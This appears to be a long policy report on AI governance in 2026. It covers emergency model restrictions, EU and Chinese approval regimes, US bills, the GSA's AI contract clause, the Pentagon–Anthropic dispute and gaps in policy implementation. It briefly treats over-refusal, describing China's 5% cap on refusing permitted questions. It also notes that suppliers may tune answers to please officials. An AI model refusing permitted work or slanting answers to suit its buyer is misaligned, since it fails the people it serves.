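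Recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder to build a licensing system out of old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before deciding questions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. In February 2026, it held that an economic emergency statute did not let the president impose tariffs. Judges still defer more to the executive on national security, so a short emergency restriction might survive. A permanent approval system for general-purpose AI based on an export law would be much harder to defend.

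### The case for acting quickly

If a model lets ordinary criminals break into hospitals and banks, they may do a lot of harm in the first week after its release, while Congress needs months at best to pass a law. Restricting a model by mistake also does less harm than leaving a dangerous one on the market. When Lutnick restricted Fable, its users had to work with other models for 19 days, but some of the damage from a dangerous model may be permanent.

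People who agree on little else support the argument. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Days before the cancelled ceremony in May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked the president to make testing mandatory. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, that the June order built a workable structure but was wrong to leave it voluntary. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set in law and based on technical facts.

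The need to act quickly does not excuse a lack of preparation, though. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico, in remarks repeated by PYMNTS, that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed, leaving an "almost vibes-based system". CAISSI's thin resources, described in the last section, support his claim. Officials need good judgement to use an emergency power well, and according to Anthropic, they recalled Fable over an ability that rival models already had.

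### Europe can withdraw a model but does not approve it

The EU AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model, so the executive who spoke of "European-style" licensing had the wrong comparison. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the compute threshold. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice also agree to send the AI Office a report on the model's risks by about the time they release it, but they can go ahead without waiting for a response.

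The Commission's powers apply after a model's release, and it has been able to use all of them since August 2026. It can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. Anthropic could not easily have done the same in Washington.

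These powers are only four months old, so the Commission's record under an older law, the Digital Services Act, gives a better idea of how it behaves. That law makes very large platforms assess the risks of an important new feature before they launch it. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok for launching a rewards programme in France and Spain without such an assessment, and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok withdrew it within days and later made a binding promise not to bring it back. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X, partly over whether it had assessed the risks of its Grok chatbot before adding it to the platform. By then Grok had already produced sexualised images of real people, which shows the main drawback of acting after release.

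### China tests chatbots before the public can use them

China comes closest to making a test a condition of release. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The developer tests its own model and submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which runs its own checks before passing the case to the national office. An app built on a model that has already completed this process needs only a simpler registration.

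The technical standard that also governs training data sets the pass marks for the test. A developer must draw at least 1,000 questions from a question bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. The 5% limit stops developers from passing with a model that refuses everything.

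Baidu, the Chinese search company, showed its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, when regulators cleared the first group of chatbots. By March 2025 they had accepted 346 services. Officials also punish companies that skip the process. In 2024, authorities in Chongqing ordered the operator of an AI writing site to suspend its service for 15 days.

China's hundreds of approvals show that a state can test models before release without halting its industry. But the Chinese test is easier to run than a test for dangerous abilities. It checks a chatbot's answers against a list of 31 risks, from subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy, and a reviewer can judge an answer in seconds. The test doesn't measure how well a model can hack, so a model could pass it and still be as dangerous as Mythos.

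### What Congress could do

Several bills would give American testing a basis in law, but any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The Great American AI Act, still a draft, includes security testing of frontier models. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations before deployment, mainly to prevent discrimination. The Center for American Progress names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with the problems that the June recall exposed. The center wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, as long as the government discloses the restriction and courts can review it. Congress might also keep the power to override the restriction.

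The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, goes furthest. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP unless they take part. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Companies would have to take the test before release, but they would not have to pass it. Another weakness, shared by any rule with a threshold that high, is that it would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026.

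In March 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to the White House that developers work voluntarily with a federal body on security, and that those who did so be exempt from state laws on the security of frontier models. The exemption would give companies a reason to join other than fear of a letter from the Commerce Secretary. But a company that expected a bad test result could still stay out, and states could no longer apply those laws to the companies that joined.

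A law requiring AI models to pass a test before release would have to specify who must prove what. Drug regulators require the manufacturer to prove that a medicine is safe enough, but AI tests cannot yet support such a rule because a failed attack establishes much less about a model than a successful one. Congress could therefore let officials block a model for a few weeks once they have shown that it has a dangerous capability that models already on the market lack. Officials would have to convince a judge to block it for longer. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale under that rule.

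## How far can government purchasing shape AI?

A government without the power to license an AI model can still refuse to buy it. Purchasing can steer AI in four ways. An agency can buy so much of a product that companies develop it sooner or in a different form. It can attach conditions to a contract, such as a ban on training models with its data. It can exclude a supplier, or anyone who uses that supplier's products. It can also write terms that other buyers copy. Buying in bulk influences what companies develop only if the government is a large part of the market, but even a small customer can impose conditions that are cheap for suppliers to meet.

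### When the government bought nearly every microchip

The usual example of bulk buying is the integrated circuit, which puts several transistors on one piece of silicon. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented it in 1958 and 1959. Early circuits cost far more than the separate transistors they replaced, so makers of commercial computers had little use for them. But they suited NASA's Apollo spacecraft and the Air Force's Minuteman II missile, which each needed a small guidance computer and for which weight and reliability mattered more than price.

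The economist John Tilton collected the sales figures in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). The government's share covers equipment for the military, NASA and a few other agencies.

| Year | US production | Average price of a circuit | Government share | Government purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% | $4 million |
| 1963 | $16 million | $31.60 | 94% | $15 million |
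| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% | $35 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | $8.33 | 72% | $57 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% | $78 million |
| 1967 | $228 million | $3.32 | 43% | $98 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% | $115 million |

Apollo's designers built their computer from thousands of copies of one simple circuit. Manufacturers that made the same part repeatedly learned to make it with fewer defects, and its price fell by 95% in six years. Commercial buyers then entered the market, so the government's share of it shrank even though government purchases grew almost thirtyfold.

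Government orders were only part of the cause. Both companies had paid for much of the original research themselves, and Fairchild sped up the change by selling some circuits to civilian customers below cost. Private demand would probably have come some years later without the government. The government's role was to pay $50 for a part that nobody else wanted at that price.

### How much Washington spends on AI

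AI companies have many customers besides the government, but federal spending on AI is growing quickly. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) counts 1,743 federal AI contracts, on which agencies have committed to pay $7.2 billion. The total could reach $91.8 billion if agencies use every option in those contracts, and the Defense Department accounts for 98.9% of that potential value. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by the same researchers (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026), reports that commitments were $675 million in 2024, so they have grown more than tenfold.

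Even so, $7.2 billion is about 0.7% of all federal contract spending, which is expected to exceed $1 trillion this year, according to Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026). It is about 0.3% of the $2.5 trillion forecast for worldwide AI spending in 2026 in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026). Over half of that goes to infrastructure. The federal share of worldwide spending on AI services and software, which are closer to what agencies buy, is still only about 0.7%.

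These counts depend heavily on what qualifies as an AI contract. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* finds $740 million of AI obligations to small businesses alone in 2024, more than Dawson and colleagues find for all businesses that year. Deltek also finds that defence spending on AI grew by only 1% from 2022 to 2024. Some of the recent surge may therefore come from agencies describing more purchases as AI. But even if the true federal total were three times as high, it would be about 2% of the market for services and software.

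The share is also small for the companies that train frontier models. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year and Anthropic's at about $9 billion. The Pentagon had given each of them a contract worth up to $200 million that July. If both had collected the full amount in one year, the total would have been about 1.4% of their combined revenue. At Anthropic's rate of spending in late 2026, $200 million pays for less than two days of computing.

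Most of the federal money goes to companies that fit AI into government systems. Dawson and colleagues name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the largest by contract value. Palantir earned about two-fifths of its 2025 revenue from the US government, so it has good reason to build what the Pentagon asks for. Bulk buying can still shape military software, where the government is the main customer, as it once shaped guidance computers, but it gives the government little influence over what OpenAI or Anthropic trains next.

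### The General Services Administration's clause

Governments can shape AI with less spending by attaching conditions to their contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts from which other federal agencies can order, and since 19 October 2026 it has required a clause on AI in new contracts. It published drafts in March and June and took comments on each. The final text is a "deviation" from GSA's usual regulations, so it already applies, although the formal rulemaking is still to come.

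| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that a contractor supplied, or used itself, on a GSA contract | Language models, except in common commercial products or where they were incidental | Language-model products that agencies buy and that handle government data, including document tools |
| Data | A government licence for "any lawful Government purpose" | No such licence; no training on government data | Also defines records that reveal how the government works |
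| Outputs | No "ideological dogma" | "Unbiased AI principles" | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign components | Banned | A preference for American models; no control by adversary governments | Some relief for fully open models and open-source components |
| Suspension | – | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

The terms on data are the least controversial. The June draft prohibited suppliers from training their models on an agency's documents. A model trained on them might later reveal them to other customers. The final clause also defines "government usage context", which Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal the government's methods or non-public activities. For example, if an agency suddenly asked hundreds of questions about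 one foreign port, the pattern could give away a plan even if no single question did. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test.

The terms on outputs come from a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI", which directs agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. GSA's March draft gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The draft could also have made contractors pay for removing a model that broke the rule. The final version limits that cost to 25% of the affected order. It calls on suppliers to make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure a model so that its answers are accurate and indicate any uncertainty.

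A supplier can do much of this without training a new model. Developers commonly steer a model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions it receives before each user's question, and they can give government customers a different prompt from everyone else. The condition may therefore change the answers civil servants see without changing the public product.

GSA greatly loosened its proposed limits on foreign components between March and June. The March draft prohibited any AI component that a non-American company had made or controlled, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. That ban would have covered much ordinary open-source software. The June draft instead told contractors to "maximize" their use of American models. It allowed incidental foreign parts, such as published research, but not core parts from an entity under an adversary government's control (Holland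 & Knight, 2026).

The final clause distinguishes between two kinds of open model. A fully open model has public code and training data as well as public weights. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that a contractor need not pass the foreign-control rules on to the supplier of a fully open model, but must do so for an open-weight model. Most leading downloadable models, American and Chinese, have public weights but not fully public training data. The distinction makes some sense, because outsiders can check training data for tampering only if they have it.

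Two further terms could help with safety. A supplier must tell the agency within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards, increases its bias or makes it less truthful. The clause also lets agencies access a replacement model and run their own tests on it, according to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026). An agency can use these rights only if it has someone who can test a model.

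How much spending the clause covers depends on individual contracting officers, who can choose whether to add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, in November. Deltek found that agencies bought about $5.6 billion of AI from 2022 to 2024, but only $231 million of it through the schedule. They bought $3.5 billion through Alliant 2, another GSA contract. The Pentagon also writes many of its own contracts.

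### What suppliers still oppose

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir asked the agency to withdraw it, arguing that GSA lacked authority to make a rule for the whole government and that it was irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for another company's model. Nvidia objected from the developers' side, as Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) describes. It argued that someone who publishes a model for anyone to download may never see government data or have a contract with the government, and so couldn't meet the obligations.

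GSA accepted part of Nvidia's argument, so a subcontractor now has duties only if it handles government data. GSA also exempted tools that contractors use internally. Palantir got less of what it wanted, because the main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause. The main contractor must use its best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors and must report a material violation within 72 hours.

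Some other requests failed. ACT (2026), which represents small technology companies, asked GSA to exempt open-weight developers that host nothing and to leave standard commercial terms in place. The clause overrides any supplier's policy or terms of service that conflict with it. BSA, a trade group for large software companies, wanted GSA to remove the limits on foreign open-source components and confine most duties to developers of language models. The Alliance for Digital Innovation welcomed many of the changes but still thinks some terms could discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

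A rule that holds a contractor responsible for a model it cannot inspect may produce more paperwork than safety. But when a contractor uses another company's model, the agency has no contract with the developer, so no one is responsible for choosing a sound model unless the contractor is.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2025 Claude became the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company allow its model to be used for "all lawful purposes".

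The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should have no veto over operations. Anthropic replied that surveillance law did not yet account for AI's ability to assemble a detailed picture of a person from data the government may legally buy. It also thought current models were too unreliable to choose targets without human control.

Anthropic refused to give way, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy could use to sabotage American systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day, and said it too excluded domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A week later GSA published its March draft, which included the licence for any lawful purpose.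 Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) links the draft to the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic.

Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This threatened Anthropic far more than losing a $200 million contract, because it depends on Amazon, Google and Nvidia for computing power, and all three sell to the Pentagon. Enforced literally, the announcement would have worked like an export control aimed at an American company. The formal order was narrower, and Anthropic understood it to cover only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

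Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court and noted that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under another statute while it considered the company's challenge. The August ruling mentioned in the last section held that the administration's attempts to punish the company were unlawful.

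The government therefore kept its ordinary freedom to choose a supplier, but a court stopped it from using that freedom to disguise punishment. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech. The exclusion achieved little as a means of steering AI. It did not make Anthropic drop its limits by the deadline, and it deprived agencies of a leading model. It may have influenced other companies more, since they saw, before any court had ruled, what could happen to a company that refused.

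### Excluding Chinese models

Excluding a foreign supplier raises fewer constitutional problems. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adapt and only months behind the best closed models. The report recommends barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. The chairs warn that removing the Chinese models later would take companies years.

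The effect would depend on how much of a contractor's business the bar covered. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a coding tool. A rule limited to government work would hardly affect DoorDash, but it would matter more to a company that uses Cursor to write software for agencies. Congress went further in a 2018 law that stops agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei equipment, even in parts of their business unrelated to government work. A similar rule for AI would make many large companies choose between Chinese models and federal contracts.

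Such a rule would be harder to enforce for models than for equipment such as Huawei routers, which an inspector can physically find. A company can download a Chinese model, train it further and sell the result under a new name, and its customers may not know where the model came from. Contractors would need to trace each model's origin through every supplier. The GSA clause already begins to require this through written assurances from subcontractors.

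A ban without a good American substitute would also raise contractors' costs. The proposal to support American open models therefore matters as much as the ban, and it would require funding as well as a rule. For now, both are nonbinding recommendations to agencies.

### Terms that other buyers copy

A small customer can sometimes change a whole market. In 1964 Congress told GSA to set safety standards for the cars it bought, which were well under 1% of American sales. GSA asked for features such as padded dashboards and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Carmakers put many of them into all their cars because building a separate government version would have cost more. The first national safety standards for cars, in 1967, drew on GSA's list.

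AI developers face a similar choice when a condition concerns training, since a separate frontier model for the government would be very expensive. But many conditions concern storage, logging or instructions, and developers can meet those for one customer at little cost, as they already run separate services for government data. So contract terms, such as a requirement that a model resist a particular kind of attack, are most likely to spread to other customers when they change the model itself.

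Buyers can also copy the wording directly. Zava recommends that private companies borrow GSA's combination of notice, access to the replacement model and tests by the buyer, but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

American states can formally share contract terms through cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others buy from it without holding their own competition. Both good and bad clauses can spread quickly this way. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classifies 77% of their provisions as boilerplate. Only 5.3% deal with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

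Those percentages suggest that states rarely use purchasing to steer AI. They don't measure how well the contracts protect people, because one strong provision can protect people better than several vague ones. Some of the contracts last a decade or more, so an omission can persist for years. The Federation of American Scientists proposes standard clauses, closer review of riskier purchases, and a fact sheet about each product as a condition of award. San José already leads a coalition of public agencies that share a fact sheet for this purpose.

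Britain is trying to gain influence by pooling its cloud purchases. Its government spends about £1 billion a year on cloud computing and storage, mostly through separate departments. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Government launches new cloud buying program* that a new National Cloud Infrastructure Programme will centralise this spending, with the first stage due in late 2027. Ministers want better prices, less reliance on individual suppliers, more work for British companies and enough infrastructure to use AI widely.

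The £1 billion is existing spending, and less than the largest American technology companies invest in a day. But it is about a tenth of the British cloud market, which could be enough to win better terms on moving data between suppliers. A steady public contract could also help a British company grow. However, Amazon and Microsoft each have 30–40% of the market, and a single large contract may suit them better than many small ones. The outcome depends on whether officials divide the work into contracts that smaller companies can bid for.

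### Discounts and dependence

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their AI services for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency. GSA arranged these deals under a programme called OneGov. By August 2026 GSA had extended some agreements and claimed that the whole programme had saved over $1.6 billion (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*).

Critics worry that by the time the discounts end, leaving a product will be expensive because staff are used to it and engineers have connected it to internal systems. Suppose an agency has 10,000 users and the normal price is $30 per user per month. Its annual bill would rise from one dollar to $3.6 million. *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026) reports that McKinsey expects agencies to move to commercial prices through 2027, and that McKinsey says AI agents use 5 to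 30 times as many tokens per task as simple chatbot questions.

Deep discounts also weaken the conditions a government attaches to its contracts. A supplier that earns $1 from a contract loses almost nothing if the government cancels it. The supplier might still comply in the hope of later sales, but then the government's leverage comes from that hope rather than from money it already pays.

Defenders can point out that several companies sell models of similar ability and that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, so a large price rise would invite a rival to undercut it. White House purchasing rules from 2025 also direct agencies to protect themselves against lock-in, for instance by ensuring they can move their data. Paying more for the first year would not by itself have made agencies less dependent on their suppliers.

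The removal of Claude was a partial test of this. The president gave the Pentagon six months to replace it, which suggests that an agency can change suppliers, but only slowly once a model is part of sensitive work. Dependence probably comes more from that integration than from the opening price. An agency that regularly runs its own tasks on a second company's model will find it easier to switch and will know what it would lose by switching.

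### Conditions that serve political ends

An agency that can use a contract to demand accurate answers can also use it to demand answers that suit it. GSA removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", to the relief of many who had commented. Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) takes its title from Tillipman's reaction. But suppliers must still provide documents and test methods tied to those principles if an agency asks. The government may also still test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".

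Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that people could understand "ideological" in very different ways, and that the phrase might become a pretext for rejecting a supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the clause to pressure a company, but he considers the final version much better balanced than the drafts because it contains much less that officials could use this way.

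Any buyer has to judge quality, and a government would be foolish to buy a model that inserts political opinions into tax advice. But although the final clause made the standard for outputs milder, it also made suspension easier. Officials may now suspend a model at any time and test it for any factor they choose, which gives a supplier that wants to keep its contract a reason to guess what those officials would like to read.

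Courts offer some protection, as Anthropic found, but a smaller company might not survive a long lawsuit against its largest customer. GSA could use the formal rulemaking to reduce this risk by publishing its tests and requiring a written reason for each suspension. A supplier could then run the same tests on its own model and, if the stated reason was false, show that to a judge.

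## Do governments carry out the AI policies they adopt?

Like any AI policy, the new GSA clause depends on officials who can apply it. A government can publish a strategy in a day, but carrying it out can take years of hiring, spending and negotiation. Researchers have now checked how far several places have got with that work.

### The American plan after a year

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) divides the plan into 103 recommendations and reports the status of each as of 27 August 2026. It counts only progress that the public can verify.

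| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly carried out | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

"Completed" here means that an agency produced the document, programme or decision recommended in the plan, whether or not anything changed as a result. Agencies may also have acted on recommendations marked "not publicly verifiable", because some security work is secret. Agencies had therefore produced something for at least 61 recommendations (59%), and possibly for as many as 94.

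Agencies did best where one department could finish the job by issuing a document. They did worse where they needed construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments:

- **Data centres.** Officials put two projects on a fast track for federal permits and chose several federal sites. The Center found no finished data centre and no measured cut in waiting times that it could credit to the plan.
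- **Electricity.** The Department of Energy offered about $1.9 billion for better transmission lines, but there is no sign yet of new capacity.
- **Exports.** The Commerce Department received 78 applications to its programme for selling American AI abroad. By late August it had not publicly named any packages to support.
- **Purchasing.** GSA gave agencies new ways to buy AI, but government auditors found that four agencies, including GSA itself, were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases.
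- **Testing.** CAISI published several evaluations, and no public record shows how other agencies use them.

A year is a short time to build a power line, and the Center blames the general difficulty of building in America more than the administration. Its review is less reliable on chips. The Center says the administration has yet to make major revisions to Biden-era export controls, but the Commerce Department had already opened the way for H200 sales to China in January.

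An earlier review of public records, cited in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), had a lower figure. It could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. The two reviews counted different things, so the difference doesn't show that the federal government has improved.

### Europe's missing authorities

Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess products before they go on sale.

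*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most countries were behind schedule a week before the deadline. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In mid-June, artificialintelligenceact.eu counted nine countries with both authorities. Another twelve had named one authority, made an announcement or drafted a law, and six had named none.

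Denmark named its authorities before the deadline, in May 2025, and Italy did so in a law that September. Ireland gave the work to 15 existing regulators and planned a new national AI office to coordinate them, so many offices need access to AI expertise. The Act also requires each authority to have enough permanent staff who understand AI and fundamental rights, but a country's list of authorities doesn't show whether they do.

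Every member state has, by contrast, identified the authorities that protect fundamental rights. Those bodies already existed, so governments only had to list them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI, partly because many countries had not set up supervisory authorities and partly because the technical standards were late. Without a postponement, companies would have had to comply before they had detailed instructions for doing so. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had already asked for a pause.

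The resulting law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This gave companies 16 more months to comply, after governments had missed their own deadline. The duties cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for AI used in areas such as hiring and credit. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2028. The delay did not affect the AI Office's powers over frontier models.

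### What a regulatory sandbox requires

The Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new AI system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. Britain's financial regulator ran the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, for firms whose products didn't fit well into existing rules.

In a sandbox under the AI Act, the company and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing the system before it goes on sale. The authority must offer broad and equal access, keep up with demand, and give priority to small European firms. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence of compliance. A company that follows the plan in good faith also avoids administrative fines under the Act for what happens in the sandbox.

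Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, doubts that these sandboxes will attract many companies. Participation is voluntary, the regulator can't relax the Act's requirements, and finishing the programme doesn't create a legal presumption that the system complies. A company may also hesitate to show a regulator its unfinished product when it could follow the technical standards instead.

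Sandboxes take a lot of staff time for each company they help. If countries interpret the Act differently, companies may also shop for the most convenient sandbox, so Ahern wants the Commission to issue common rules and guidance. Financial sandboxes give some reason for hope, since studies link their introduction to more investment in financial technology. But there is little research on whether they work, and a country that has not yet named an authority is unlikely to run a sandbox well.

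### North Carolina's inventories

North Carolina is a useful case because it acted early and published most of what it did. Gaikwad and colleagues studied how the state governs its own use of AI, for example in decisions about welfare benefits. They interviewed nine members of the council that advises on the state's AI policy, five before the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also analysed 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina. A language model suggested labels for each passage and a researcher checked every label the team kept, but only people judged whether a provision was binding.

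The researchers call what they found "visibility-first governance". State agencies must already keep inventories of their AI systems and monitor them, and a governor's order of September 2025 requires an oversight team in each cabinet agency. Officials can therefore find out which AI systems the state runs, but residents have gained much less. Agencies must tell people whom AI may affect, but the policy that requires this expressly creates no enforceable right. Someone refused benefits can use the ordinary appeal process, but no AI policy in the study gives that person a right to learn that AI was involved, to challenge its role or to have its error corrected.

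Part of the explanation is legal. A governor can order an inventory alone, but a right to sue requires legislation, and two bills with enforcement provisions have not moved in the legislature since spring 2025. Staffing is also a factor, because an existing office can compile a list, while a complaints process needs new people with authority to change decisions. One council member said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." The same member said that the staff who would carry out the roadmap were overwhelmed, and that its drafters had paced some commitments accordingly.

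The federal record is similar. Since December 2020, the US government has required agencies to list their uses of AI, and that rule has stayed in force through two changes of president. A requirement to notify people, added in 2024, lasted until April 2025.

Each of the roadmap's 25 recommendations has an owner and a date, so outsiders can check whether North Carolina follows through. A public feedback channel is due in December 2026, and disclosure of AI in benefits decisions is due in March 2027. Gaikwad and colleagues worry that legislators may meanwhile conclude from the inventories that AI is already under control, though they have no evidence this has happened. They interviewed only council members, so the people who must do the work and those the systems affect may see the delays differently.

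### What the international indices count

Two indices published in 2026 compare countries' capacity to govern AI. The first, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, comes from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, from lawmaking to emergency response. Researchers answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and use the answers to place it in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S (highest) to D (lowest). The index gives no overall ranking.

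A country reaches tier C for coordination between agencies, for example, if it has a coordinating body, a regulator with powers over AI or a national safety institute. Tier S requires all three, plus published decisions, regulatory guidance and a record of departments acting jointly. Countries can therefore often reach the lower tiers by setting up institutions, but must show that those institutions are active to reach the top ones. Even so, a country can reach the second tier for standards with national standards, a seat on the international committee and a published work plan.

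About two-thirds of the countries are in the top two tiers for setting standards, but only about a quarter are in those tiers for reporting AI incidents and about a fifth for controlling how AI is deployed. This fits the American and European evidence that governments produce documents before they put policies into practice.

The yes-or-no method hides differences in size. A dedicated budget counts as a yes whether it is $1 million or $100 million, so CAISSI and its much better-funded British counterpart would get the same answer. Company work also counts toward some questions, so a country can reach the second tier for safety testing if its companies publish enough test results, even if its government has no testers.

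The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, released in July 2026, covers 135 countries. Its main finding is that enforcement and oversight are not keeping pace with new laws and strategies (Financial Nigeria, *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*). *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* reports that the index uses 68,138 data points across 38 indicators, some of which concern implementation and the participation of civil society (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). A network of regional experts helped build the index (African Wireless Communications, 2026).

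Both indices thus measure some of what government bodies do, as well as whether they exist. But evidence that a regulator investigated a company doesn't show that anyone became safer. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) finds a similar gap in indicators from the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank, which largely don't measure whether institutions correct their mistakes.

Secrecy also distorts the scores. The World Internet Conference records a "no" when its researchers find no evidence, so a government that publishes little looks unprepared. Prabhakar and colleagues propose marking such items as impossible to score and leaving them out of the average. Their method doesn't measure results either, since it scores only what a country's policies provide on paper.

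### Why policies stall, and what money can fix

| Cause | Example | What money can do | What money can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and hiring | CAISSI's appropriation pays for fewer than 30 people | Hire more specialists | Exceed a legal pay scale or limit on posts |
| Short budgets | North Carolina's roadmap relies on moving existing funds | Solve the problem, if the commitment lasts several years | Bind a later legislature that wants to cut |
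| Changes of leadership | Washington redirected its AI Safety Institute in under two years | Endow a research body outside government | Protect an agency from a hostile minister or president |
| Divided authority | The EU needs action from 27 governments | Pay for staff who coordinate | Give one body another's legal powers |
| Dependence on companies for information | Laboratories keep training compute secret | Pay people who can interpret the records | Force a company to hand them over |

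More money would help most with hiring. Tran notes that regulators may have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to use them. A larger budget can fix this fairly quickly if the law also lets an agency pay what specialists earn elsewhere. A single large grant would help less than a smaller sum guaranteed for five years, because few experts will leave a secure job for one that may disappear at the next budget.

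Changes of leadership are harder to protect against. Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* proposes an independent institute with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, paid from an endowment that the donor could not take back. At 4% annual spending, the endowment would need to be $300 million. This funding would protect the institute's research from politics, but the institute would not test models, see companies' private data or enforce anything, so governments would still need agencies that the next election can disrupt.

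Divided authority and missing information are mainly legal problems. A governor can't create a right to sue by spending more money, and even a well-staffed agency needs a law before it can demand a company's records.

### Private bodies that certify developers

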